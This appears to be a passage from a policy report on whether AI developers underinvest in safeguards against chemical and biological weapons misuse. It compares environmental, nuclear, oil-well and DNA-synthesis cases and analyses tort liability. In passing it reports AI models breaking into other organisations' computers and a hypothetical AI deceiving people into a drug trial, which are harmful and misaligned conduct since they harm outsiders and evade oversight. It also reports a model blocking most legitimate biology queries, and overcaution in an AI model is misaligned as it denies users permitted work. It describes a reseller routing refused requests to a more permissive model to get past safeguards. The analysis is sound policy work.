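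Open-weight releases leave the widest gap in protection because most safeguards stop working once the weights are public. Reflection judged its Beam model partly by comparing it with Kimi K3. That standard depends on what rivals have released, not on how much harm further safeguards could prevent. However, spending little on safeguards is not necessarily a mistake for a developer whose model is too weak to help with a weapon.

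### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's share-offering document of October 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. The equivalent SpaceX document devotes 38 of more than 250 pages to them, by Mint's count. According to NDTV, Anthropic tells investors that people could use its models to help develop chemical and biological weapons, and that its safeguards could be bypassed or "fail to operate as intended". The company also warns that its models may improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

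Such warnings are weak evidence of what managers fear, since investors who were warned have a weaker case if they sue. The document is more useful as a guide to how misuse would hurt the company. If Anthropic believes, as it tells investors, that another developer's accident could damage its own reputation and bring stricter regulation, it has a financial reason to reduce the risk from its competitors' models as well as its own. Some of its conduct is consistent with this motive and would be hard to explain if it cared only about lawsuits over its own models. It published the design of its cheaper classifiers, warned other developers about the users it had banned, and put biological weapons first in a legislative proposal for the industry.

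A less flattering explanation for the leading developers' calls for regulation is that stricter rules for everyone would hold back competitors. The Hindustan Times reports that some people see these calls as an attempt to restrict open-weight models in favour of the closed ones the developers sell. Developers can have both motives, and either would lead them to call for regulation.

The company's employees are another source of pressure. Anthropic warns investors that people who joined because of its safety commitments may lose morale or trust in its leaders if they think it is not living up to them. For a company that competes for a small number of skilled researchers, this could be a more immediate problem than a lawsuit. But the pressure depends on whether the company seems careless to its staff, who can judge only the safeguards they know about. The contractor gap lasted eleven months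 even though the company was full of people who cared about the subject.

### Whether customers and investors reward safeguards

Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, and Fortune used the heading "Safety leads to sales" in its profile of the company. But safety here includes much more than preventing CBRN misuse. A bank that chooses Claude because it is less likely to leak data or mislead clients gains nothing extra from a filter that blocks help with weapons. Its purchase rewards Anthropic's general reputation, to which CBRN safeguards may contribute only a little.

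The evidence that customers dislike restrictions is clearer. Users complained in June 2026 when they learned that Fable 5 had hidden limits on helping people build advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, but warned that users might see more mistaken refusals as it adjusted its classifiers. Those limits did not concern weapons, but a case in Anthropic's September report did. An illicit reseller knew that the many virologists among its customers disliked Claude's refusals, so its developer built a system that sent refused requests to a competitor's more permissive model. The competitor gained the business that Anthropic's safeguard had turned away, as assumed in the two-firm game. This single case does not show how many ordinary customers do the same.

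Investors have given no clear sign of rewarding or punishing developers for their safety decisions. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026, the month it dropped its pledge to pause, to about $965 billion in May. Its annualised revenue then grew from about $47 billion in May to $65 billion at the end of July, even though it had blocked most biology use of its new model and taken that model off the market for weeks. A company growing this fast could lose many customers over its safeguards, or some investors over its promises, without the losses being visible in these figures.

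Public and political attention has mostly gone to other dangers. When Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap, most press coverage led with its higher estimate of the risk from AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, according to The Next Web. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, pressed Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' computers. The first break-in went unnoticed for about three months. Those break-ins had happened, whereas nobody has yet traced a CBRN attack to a developer's model. The penalty for an attack could be severe, but a developer setting next year's budget can only guess at it.

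### What disclosure would allow a test

A low budget does not prove that a developer is underinvesting. Anthropic's classifiers became far cheaper and, in the company's own tests, harder to defeat, so a regulator who tracked only spending would have recorded the improvement as a cut. A company may also spend little because the remaining risk is small, or because screening by DNA suppliers would prevent the same attacks for less. High spending does not prove that a developer is doing enough, because the money may go to measures that do not work.

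A company spends too little on safeguards if another dollar would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm, so records of the safeguards it considered and rejected would be the most informative. Suppose its staff proposed a $20 million measure that they expected to cut the yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 20,000. The measure would have prevented $50 million of expected harm a year, and rejecting it would be evidence of underinvestment however large the rest of the budget was. If every rejected measure would have cost more than the expected harm it prevented, even a small budget would be enough.

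Companies would have to attach risk estimates to these proposals, and the estimates would be rough. Repeating one uplift trial with weaker and stronger versions of a safeguard would help show how much protection each increase in spending adds. A company would also need to report staff hours, the length of any delay, the number of legitimate requests it refused and the share of its traffic that its classifiers covered. Without that last figure, no one could have told from Anthropic's overhead in 2025 that the classifiers were missing millions of exchanges.

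Publishing all this could show attackers where a company is weak, and companies would choose flattering assumptions if nobody checked. Outside reviewers with confidential access could address both problems. METR (2026) did something similar for another risk when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It published its verdict on the original text and a second review based on the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports but had not done so by August 2026.

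## The record of other dangerous industries

No CBRN attack has been traced to an AI model, so there are no damages awards or share-price losses to study. Economists have used decades of accidents, frauds and bankruptcies in other industries to measure how firms behave when they bear more or less of the harm they cause, though the results apply only partly to AI.

| Case | How often it happens | Tracing it to a firm | Size of the harm | Criminal outsider involved |
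|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution violations | Often | Usually easy | Usually small beside a large firm's value | No |
| Accounting fraud, unsafe products | Often | Easy once discovered | Up to billions of dollars | No |
| Reactor accidents | Very rarely | Immediate | Potentially enormous | No |
| Abandoned oil and gas wells | Often | Easy, but the owner may be gone | Usually under $200,000 a well to seal | No |
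| Misuse of made-to-order DNA | No known mass-casualty attack | Possible if the seller kept records | Potentially enormous | Yes |
| CBRN misuse of AI | No known mass-casualty attack | Often hard | Potentially enormous | Yes |

### Why customers punish some harms more than others

Suppose a customer values a product at *v* and its price is *P*. He thinks it has a chance *r* of injuring him in a given year, and the injury would cost him *h*. He buys it if *v* − *rh* is greater than *P*. If news of an accident raises *r*, the product is worth less to him, and the seller has to cut the price or lose some customers. If ten million customers each expect $30 a year more harm to themselves, keeping all of them could cost the seller $300 million a year.

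Now suppose the news is about poison in a river that none of the customers live near. The product is as useful and safe for them as before. Some may dislike dealing with a polluter, but if each customer counts a stranger's dollar of loss as one cent, a price cut of only 30 cents makes up for the same $30 of harm. Keeping all the customers then costs the seller $3 million. A customer who leaves also does little for the strangers unless many others leave too.

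Trout calls these two kinds of harm product accidents and non-product accidents. He finds that market forces add to the pressure from liability mainly for product accidents or small risks, and that they exert too little pressure when a non-product accident could be catastrophic. CBRN misuse belongs in this last group, since a customer who switches to a rival's model is no safer from an attack.

### Pollution, fraud and recalls

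Economists measure a reputational penalty by taking the fall in a company's market value when bad news comes out, adjusted for the movement of the whole market, and subtracting fines, damages and clean-up costs. The remainder is the value that investors expect the company to lose because customers, suppliers or lenders will treat it worse. For example, if a company worth $10 billion loses 2% of its value on the news, the loss is $200 million. If the legal and clean-up bill comes to $190 million, reputational damage accounts for at most $10 million.

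*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) applied this method to companies that broke environmental laws. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. The researchers measured share returns over two days around the first press report and compared them with the fines, which they could document in 148 cases. Share prices fell by a statistically significant amount, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, and companies with larger penalties lost more. The researchers conclude that legal penalties discipline polluters and that reputational losses add little.

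Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, replicated the earlier findings. In more recent cases, they found smaller falls in share prices and reputational penalties that were again, on average, too small to distinguish from zero. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the second isn't fully independent of the first, but it shows that the result was not limited to the 1980s and 1990s.

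Studies of fraud have found very different results. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied companies that American regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts, and estimated that the loss of reputation was more than seven times the legal penalties. Fraud harms investors and lenders, whom the company needs again the next time it raises money. Unsafe products also harm people the company needs again, its customers. Jarrell and Peltzman, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), found that shareholders of drug and car companies lost more than the direct cost of the recalls, although later researchers disputed the result for cars.

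The contrast suggests that a developer would lose more business if its model leaked customers' data than if the model gave a stranger some help with a weapon. Two differences make this less certain. First, a typical environmental violation is minor and most customers never hear of it, whereas everyone would hear that an AI model had helped to kill thousands of people. An average over hundreds of routine violations therefore contains almost no information about such an event. Second, governments might ban the model or cancel contracts, and the developer would then lose sales even if no customer had been frightened.

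The other difference favors the developer. Regulators usually know whose pipe leaked, so investors can expect a fine within a few years. A legal penalty for a developer after an attack is much less certain, so deterrence would have to come mostly from the risk to its reputation. But the measured effect of reputation is close to zero when a company harms strangers.

### When one accident hurts the whole industry

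A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. It released little radiation, but American regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, and public opposition to nuclear power grew even where plants were well run. Orders for new reactors had already been falling, so the accident was not the only cause of the industry's decline, but it did harm utilities that had made no mistake.

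Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to cause the same kind of damage to the shared reputation of AI developers, and treats this as a collective action problem. Suppose there are five developers, and an attack with any one's model would cost each of them $20 billion in lost value. Developer A could spend $300 million a year on a safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of an attack with its model by half a percentage point. The safeguard would save A an expected $100 million a year and the other four $400 million between them, so A does not buy it. Each developer has too little reason to pay for such a safeguard itself, even though it would benefit if the others did.

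The five would gain from a rule that made all of them buy the safeguard, and the nuclear utilities set up something close to this. Within a year of the accident they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends engineers to inspect plants and tells the heads of the other utilities how each plant performed. The institute had advantages that an equivalent for AI would lack. Most utilities then had a local monopoly, so they could share safety methods without losing customers to their neighbours. There were only a few dozen utilities, none could move its plants abroad, and a federal regulator could close a plant whose owner ignored the institute's advice.

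After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, American chemical companies adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved their environmental performance no faster than other chemical companies, and possibly more slowly. The code at that time had no outside inspection and no real penalty for members that ignored it, so a careless company could join and benefit from the other members' reputation. A voluntary AI code without inspections would encourage the same behaviour.

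Even an effective industry body would spend less on prevention than society needs. In the example, the five developers together would pay up to $500 million a year for that half-point reduction in risk. If the attack would cause $1 trillion of harm, the reduction is worth $5 billion to society as a whole. The developers would therefore reject a safeguard that achieved it for $1 billion, although society would gain five times the cost.

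The example also depends on the public blaming the whole industry. If customers blamed only one developer, its rivals would profit from the disaster. Nuclear utilities could not gain customers this way because households could not switch to another company's reactor. A developer that expects to gain customers has less reason to watch its rivals, and even less to share safety methods with them.

### Firms that cannot pay

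In Shavell's model of accidents, a firm cannot lose more than it owns, which gives a rich firm a reason to hand its dangerous work to a poor one. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this in work that exposes people to substances that cause disease many years later. The delay gives a company time to arrange its affairs so that victims can claim little. They studied the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when new rules made employers more liable for such diseases.

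Alberini and Austin (1998) report in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* that especially large numbers of small manufacturing firms entered the industries with the greatest potential liability for workers' long-term health. We would expect this pattern if large companies had passed their most dangerous tasks to firms that could not pay damages. But the evidence is indirect, because small firms can enter an industry for many other reasons, and counting new firms does not show who gave them the work.

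Alberini and Austin compared American states that had made companies strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous waste with states that had not. They used federal records of chemical spills that begin in 1987. Small firms accounted for a larger share of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills in states with strict liability, but the liability rule made no difference for halogenated solvents. The records seldom identified the company responsible, so the researchers inferred the role of small firms from the mix of firms in each state.

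This kind of comparison can also mislead. A state may adopt strict liability because it has many spills, and the law then appears to have caused them. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later paper on the same state laws, accounts for this and finds that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. It adds that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but had not necessarily become more numerous, which weakens the case that large companies were creating them to escape the law.

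Better evidence comes from a court ruling. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up after its subsidiary. Some lower courts had already applied a similar standard, so the ruling gave new protection only to parents in other jurisdictions. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared the two groups before and after the ruling. They found that subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. These subsidiaries did not produce more, but they invested less in equipment that reduces pollution. The increase came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, for which a parent's money matters most.

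Companies can create this protection by adding layers of ownership. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each additional layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. Companies with many layers may differ in other ways, such as running older or dirtier plants, so the Bestfoods comparison is better evidence of cause and effect.

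An AI developer could use the same arrangement, or license its riskiest models to a start-up. Ringleb and Wiggins emphasise the delay before harm appears. Most weapons cause harm sooner than workplace chemicals cause cancer, but an attacker may take months or years to prepare, and a start-up can disappear in that time. The pollution studies are a weaker guide to how much a developer would respond to a change in its liability. A factory emits toxic chemicals every day and can measure how much a filter reduces them. A developer has no comparable way to measure how well a safeguard prevents a rare attack, so it might respond much less than a factory does, or respond to its fears rather than the risk.

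Richer firms may not always be safer. Alberini and Austin describe a model by the economist Bruce Larson in which care always rises with wealth only in extremely hazardous industries, where any accident would put the firm out of business. With ordinary industrial accidents, wealthier firms may take more care or less. Catastrophic misuse comes close to Larson's extreme case, so limited assets should matter more there than they do for small chemical spills.

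### The Texas bonding rule

The most detailed study of a remedy concerns oil and gas. A company that has finished with a well should plug (seal) it to keep it from polluting groundwater or leaking methane. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost of plugging at $20,000 to $180,000 per well and counts about 2.1 million abandoned, unplugged wells in the United States. A small company can take the profit from a well, declare bankruptcy and leave the plugging to the state.

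In June 2001 Texas passed a law that required every producer to have a bond or similar cover. A bond is a promise by an insurer or bank to pay up to a fixed sum if the producer does not meet its obligations. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that a bond's price depends on the producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, so a careless producer must pay more or leave the industry.

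Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's staggered start to measure its effects. Producers renewed their licences annually and needed the bond at their first renewal after February 2002. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose them. For a year, Texas therefore had producers with and without bonds facing the same oil price, and which producers had bonds was close to accidental.

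Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that the rule raised the share of companies leaving the industry in that year by about five to seven percentage points, from a base of around 10%. Small producers accounted for nearly all of the change.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of companies: share leaving in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth: share leaving in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
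| Wells abandoned by departing companies, per lease | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| Wells abandoned by departing companies, per month | About 16 | About 3 |

A lease here is the right to produce oil or gas from a piece of land. The exit figures compare the year before the rule took effect with the year it took effect. Abandoned wells became rarer once every producer had a bond.

Most of the oil kept flowing, though output from the smallest 80% of companies fell by about 5% as they became bonded. There was no similar fall at licence renewals in other years. Many small producers transferred their leases instead of closing them. Among the smallest 60% of companies, 12.8% of the best leases changed hands in the year of the rule, compared with 3.9% in the years around it. The new owners were mostly larger companies with better environmental records. Some wells that were expensive to run closed, and Boomhower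 thinks the damage they caused may have exceeded their value.

Companies that stayed also seem to have caused less damage. Violations of the state's water protection rules fell by about 23%, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69% per drilling rig. These results are less certain than those on exit because they compare Texas before and after the law, rather than bonded and unbonded companies in the same month. Boomhower checked the other rules that Texas changed at about that time and found them mostly procedural. When he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the fall in blowouts was 51%.

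Producers complained about the cost. According to the Texas House Research Organization, supporters of a 2003 bill that would have loosened the rule claimed that many small producers could not buy a bond at a reasonable price. Arscott (2025) made a fuller version of this case in *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D*, testifying in New Mexico for an association of oil producers. He argued that a company with a weak balance sheet may have to deposit the whole sum in cash, which could cost it 10% a year or more in forgone returns, and that it would still need other money to plug the well. Some companies would then close even though their wells were worth more than all the costs, including the damage. Boomhower accepts that this can happen.

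Arscott also argues that a bond is often unnecessary, because a producer that abandons its wells can lose its permits and with them all its future profits. Operators in New Mexico have done about 95% of the plugging themselves, but that average offers limited reassurance because a company about to close has no future profits to protect. He has a stronger objection to the design of the New Mexico proposal, under which a company with ten wells could see its required cover jump from $400,000 to $1.5 million because a single well had declined. A rule for AI that applied only above some level of computing power or revenue could create a similar jump, and developers would try to stay just below that level.

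Four in five of the Texas producers earned less than about $1.05 million a year in 2010 prices. They are much more like the small companies that adapt open-weight models than like Anthropic or OpenAI, whose assets would cover any accident of ordinary size. Engineers can also estimate what it costs to plug a well, so the Texas bond corresponded to a known cost. Nobody could post a bond for an attack that caused a $1 trillion epidemic. Texas insurers could use past accidents to tell careful drillers from careless ones, but an insurer that had never seen such an attack could not do the same with AI developers.

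A Texas producer that left the oil and gas industry had to give up its wells, and someone else took responsibility for them. But if a developer of open-weight models closes, users keep their copies and no new owner is responsible for them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found a milder form of this problem with wells. Companies often sell low-earning wells to companies with lower revenue, and the wells then produce about as much as comparable ones but are less likely to be plugged. A bonding rule for AI would therefore have to require a bond before a model's release, since no later owner can be made to provide one.

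### Screening orders for DNA

In all these cases the firm caused the harm itself. Companies that make DNA to order are more like AI developers, because they sell scientists a useful product that a criminal might use to build a biological weapon. The customer sends a genetic sequence, and the company makes the DNA and mails it. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

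DNA synthesis companies began screening orders before any law required it. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist bought a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA by post, and the story embarrassed the young industry. In 2009 several of the largest companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both orders and customers. The American government published voluntary guidance in 2010. The companies may well have cared about the danger itself, but they also had a shared reputation to protect and some hope of avoiding stricter rules by setting their own.

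Comparing sequences by computer is cheap, and non-profit organisations now offer free software for it. The larger expenses are having a biologist review each order the software flags and delaying honest customers. These expenses matter more as DNA becomes cheaper. If one order in a hundred needs a $100 review, the average cost is $1 an order, which is 0.1% of a $1,000 order but 2% of a $50 order. For AI developers, by contrast, the computing cost of classifiers has become less of a burden.

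The consortium has long claimed to represent about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes. Even if that is right, a customer whom a member refuses could try one of the remaining companies, some of which compete on price and check very little. People with laboratory machines that make DNA don't need to order it. Voluntary screening therefore has the same weakness as voluntary safeguards on AI models.

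Independent tests suggest that screening by the careful companies also has gaps. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, placed test orders that screening should have stopped, and nearly all of several dozen companies filled them. The sales were legal. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that screening software missed some sequences designed by AI, and that its makers fixed much of the weakness after a private warning. This is a good example of shared safety research, but it depended on outsiders testing the software.

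The industry resembles AI on three of the four features in the table: attacks are rare or unknown, the possible harm is enormous, and a criminal makes the decisive choice. It differs on tracing, because a DNA company ships a physical object to an address and can keep the record, whereas a user of an open-weight model leaves no record with the developer. A DNA company can also refuse each new order. If voluntary prevention has left large gaps in an industry with these advantages, AI developers are unlikely to close theirs by agreement alone. The consortium does show, however, that companies will pay for cheap precautions without a legal duty, as some AI developers have.

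Governments have moved slowly towards making screening compulsory. In the United States, a framework of April 2024 would have required researchers with federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, shortly after it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would legally require sellers to screen, even when their customers have no federal money. Britain's guidance of October 2024 set out how companies should screen but included no penalty for ignoring it. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would make checks compulsory across the EU if the European Parliament and the member states approve it.

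## Legal analysis: liability for misuse by others

Victims of an attack can sue a developer under tort law, which lets people claim compensation from those who wrongly harmed them. They can do so even if no statute requires the developer to have safeguards. American judges made most of tort law by deciding cases, and each state has its own version. Nobody has yet traced a CBRN attack to an AI model, so lawyers must reason from cases about guns, anthrax, medicines and chatbots.

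### A lawsuit, step by step

Suppose a man, with help from a hosted AI model, releases a poison in a public building and kills five people. He dies in the attack and leaves no money, so the victims' families sue the developer for negligence. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan finds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

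The families must first show that the developer owed them a duty of care. People and companies generally owe this duty to anyone their conduct puts at physical risk, even if a criminal directly causes the harm. But judges make exceptions to protect ordinary commerce. Car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have driving licences, and some courts have protected gun makers from suits over shootings.

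An important precedent for the families is *United States v. Stevens* (2008). A Florida man died in the 2001 anthrax attacks, and his widow sued the federal government, claiming that the anthrax came from one of its laboratories. Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory with anthrax has a duty to guard it against theft and criminal use. The government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million. The ruling would help the families most if an attacker had stolen a model's weights. A developer that sells access to its model looks more like a gun maker, so state courts might disagree about whether it owes the families a similar duty.

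Plaintiffs then have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts treat a violation of a safety statute or of industry practice as strong evidence of carelessness, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). If other developers ran classifiers on chemistry requests and the defendant did not, plaintiffs would tell the jury. Internal records could matter even more. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week, while OpenAI maintains that it tested the model thoroughly. Plaintiffs may struggle to find experts to explain such records, because many people who understand the models used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them.

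Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer that the developer was careless from the model's behaviour alone if the model had plainly malfunctioned. A model that coached a man who had announced a plan to kill would probably meet that test, but a cautious attacker would ask innocent-looking questions about industrial chemistry, and a model that answered those probably would not meet it.

Causation may be the hardest step, because the families have to show that, more likely than not, the attack would have failed without the model. Suppose people like this attacker succeed 30% of the time with other tools and 50% of the time with the model. Of every 50 who succeed with the model, 30 would have succeeded anyway, so there is only a 40% chance that it made the difference. The families would lose, even though the model raised the chance of success by two-thirds. Without other evidence, they would have to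 show that the model more than doubled the chance of success. The Active Site laboratory trial's central estimate was a 1.4-fold increase for a typical task, well below that threshold. Chat records could help by showing that the attacker was stuck until the model gave him the answer.

The families also have to show that the developer's particular failure caused the deaths. If the developer skipped a safety test, they have to show that the test would have revealed the problem and led to a safer model. Ramakrishnan cites Gabriel Weil's argument that this may be difficult because AI models are so opaque, but replies that courts often require less proof of causation when there is strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about a mistaken prescription, a federal appeals court ruled that if an act was careless because it made a certain kind of accident more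 likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury could find that the act had caused it.

The developer will argue that the killer alone caused the deaths. Courts now tend to accept this defence only if the crime was unforeseeable. Developers have warned for years that terrorists might misuse their models. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that foreseeability is a loose concept. Judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay.

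If the families win and the court values each death at $10 million, the developer owes $50 million, which any leading developer could pay. Most plausible claims end in a settlement, and a final judgment can take years or decades. After a much larger attack, the developer's assets would limit the payment, and a judge might reduce it further on the ground that enormous liability is unfair. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer awaiting a ruinous judgment may take reckless risks with its next model, because success could save the company and another disaster would cost it little more.

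Because victims need proof, a developer can also reduce its liability by choosing a riskier release. If it hosts its model, it has records that victims can demand, but if it publishes the weights, it has none. Strict liability does not offset this advantage, but under negligence a jury might decide that publishing the weights was itself careless. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harms, or that lack a safeguard used by a comparable rival. He doubts such changes would be enough, because any liability gives a company some reason not to look for evidence against itself.

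### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

The families could also bring a product liability claim, arguing that the model was defective, or ask the court to treat its release as an abnormally dangerous activity. Courts apply strict liability to such activities, which include storing explosives in a town and keeping wild animals.

| | Negligence | Product liability | Abnormally dangerous activity |
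|---|---|---|---|
| What victims must show about the developer | It took too little care | It sold or distributed a defective product | Its activity was unusually dangerous even with care |
| Attack with stolen weights | Usually covered | Not covered | Possibly covered |
| Open-weight release | Covered unless a court makes an exception | Covered only if the release had a commercial purpose | Unlikely to be covered |
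| Main uncertainty | Whether courts accept a duty to prevent misuse | Whether AI models count as products | Whether courts will extend the rule to AI |

Courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court held that a chatbot was one. Ramakrishnan points out that even if other courts agree, product liability would not apply to a model that a developer used only internally, or to a copy that a criminal intercepted on its way to a government tester.

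Courts have also been reluctant to impose strict liability on companies that sell dangerous things to others. In a 1985 case about a handgun, Oregon's Supreme Court held that the danger must come from the activity itself, not from improper use. An activity also becomes harder to call abnormal as more people take it up, so strict liability may be least available when dangerous models are most widespread. A legislature could still declare certain AI capabilities abnormally dangerous despite these precedents.

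Weil wants strict liability partly because he thinks negligence covers only failures to take precautions. On his view, a developer that took every known precaution could release a very dangerous model and owe nothing for the harm it causes. Ramakrishnan disagrees and cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI model, though developers would reply that the model, unlike such a drug, helps millions of people.

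Shavell found that limited assets weaken a firm's incentives to take care less under negligence than under strict liability, and Ramakrishnan applies this to AI. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets and two ways of releasing a model, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would do $1 trillion of damage with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more dangerous one, which earns more. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the more dangerous release because either disaster would take all its assets. Under negligence, choosing the safer release improves its chance of owing nothing.

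Another of his examples shows the limits of this advantage. A developer with $5 billion faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can lower the chance to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million or to 0.1% for $200 million. The $200 million programme is best for society. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the $10 million programme, which brings its total expected cost to $60 million. If courts define reasonable care as the $50 million programme, the developer adopts it and owes nothing. If courts instead require the $200 million programme, the developer spends only $10 million, because its total expected cost is then still $60 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt even the most expensive programme, but on his figures the incentive is too small to change the developer's choice.

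### Benefits that developers do not capture

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay for all the harm from their models, although they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a model has a feature that helps with vaccine research. Each year the feature is worth $500 million to society, earns the developer $50 million and leads to $100 million of expected harm through misuse. Society gains $400 million, but a developer liable for all the harm loses $50 million, so it withdraws the feature. Under negligence, a court could decide that offering the feature was reasonable, so the developer would not be liable and would keep it.

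Weil proposes that governments subsidise such benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not affect how a model answers a particular question. The developer would receive the money whether or not the model helped the vaccine researcher, and would still be liable if the researcher turned out to be an attacker. The subsidy would have to depend on which capabilities a developer offered and to whom, and he doubts any government could run such a scheme.

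Weil also argues that liability mostly pushes developers towards measures that reduce risk without giving up much benefit. Anthropic's classifiers seldom refuse ordinary customers, which supports his view. Ramakrishnan's view finds support in the launch of Fable 5, when Anthropic blocked most queries from biologists. Anthropic did this without strict liability, which might have made the company slower to narrow the block.

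Weil points out that negligence gives developers little reason to invent better safety practices, because reasonable care usually means following established ones. Under strict liability, any invention that prevents harm saves the developer money.

A compromise would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan objects that courts could not clearly separate these from other capabilities. His examples come from hacking, where attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. He accepts that the ability to design or make new pathogens without human help could plausibly count as abnormally dangerous. The compromise may therefore work better for the worst biological misuse than for hacking, although a model's ordinary help with virology would still be hard to classify.

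### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Neither negligence nor strict liability can make a developer pay in full for a disaster that bankrupts it. Weil therefore proposes that when a model causes modest harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the expected harm of that catastrophe.

Suppose an attacker uses a model to make a biological weapon that kills five people. At $10 million a life, the developer owes their families $50 million. Experts persuade the jury that, when the developer released the model, there was a 0.1% chance that someone would use it to start an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. That is 100 expected deaths, which adds $1 billion. The developer pays $1.05 billion in total, far more than it would usually pay for five deaths, but a company like Anthropic could afford it.

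A release may lead to several incidents, and charging the full $1 billion each time would punish the developer repeatedly for the same risk. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* divides the total among them with a formula:

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>).

*S* is the punitive award in one case, and *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the compensation in that case, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total payable harm that the release could have been expected to cause. The last fraction adjusts for how closely this kind of incident is linked to the catastrophe. The table omits this adjustment and assumes that each incident does $50 million of harm.

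| Assumption | Punitive award in this case |
|---|---|
| One incident expected, and the court correctly puts the chance of an epidemic at 0.1% | $1 billion |
| The court puts the chance at 1% | $10 billion |
| The court puts the chance at 0.01% | $100 million |
| Four incidents expected | $250 million |
| A one-in-ten chance of a single incident | $10 billion |

Tenfold errors in either direction do not cancel out. If a court is equally likely to award $10 billion or $100 million for a $1 billion risk, the developer expects to pay about $5 billion, so it may give up useful work to avoid liability. Experts can disagree by much more than tenfold. The high and low estimates of outbreak risk in Parry and colleagues' survey were 200-fold apart, so lawyers for each side could easily find a qualified witness to support a very high or very low award.

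Courts would also set the wrong award if they misjudged how many incidents to expect. If they expected one when four were likely, they would award $1 billion each time, or $4 billion in total. Weil's formula uses the harm a release was expected to do, but he also suggests that a court could estimate the harm the model has actually done. If an incident had only a one-in-ten chance of happening, counting actual harm would produce an award of $1 billion, but before the release the developer would expect to pay only $100 million, a tenth of what the risk is worth.

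### Objections to Weil's proposal

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few victims of AI could prove. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The award in the example is 20 times the compensation. In Weil's own example, where an AI system deceives people into joining a drug trial, the award is 200 times the compensation.

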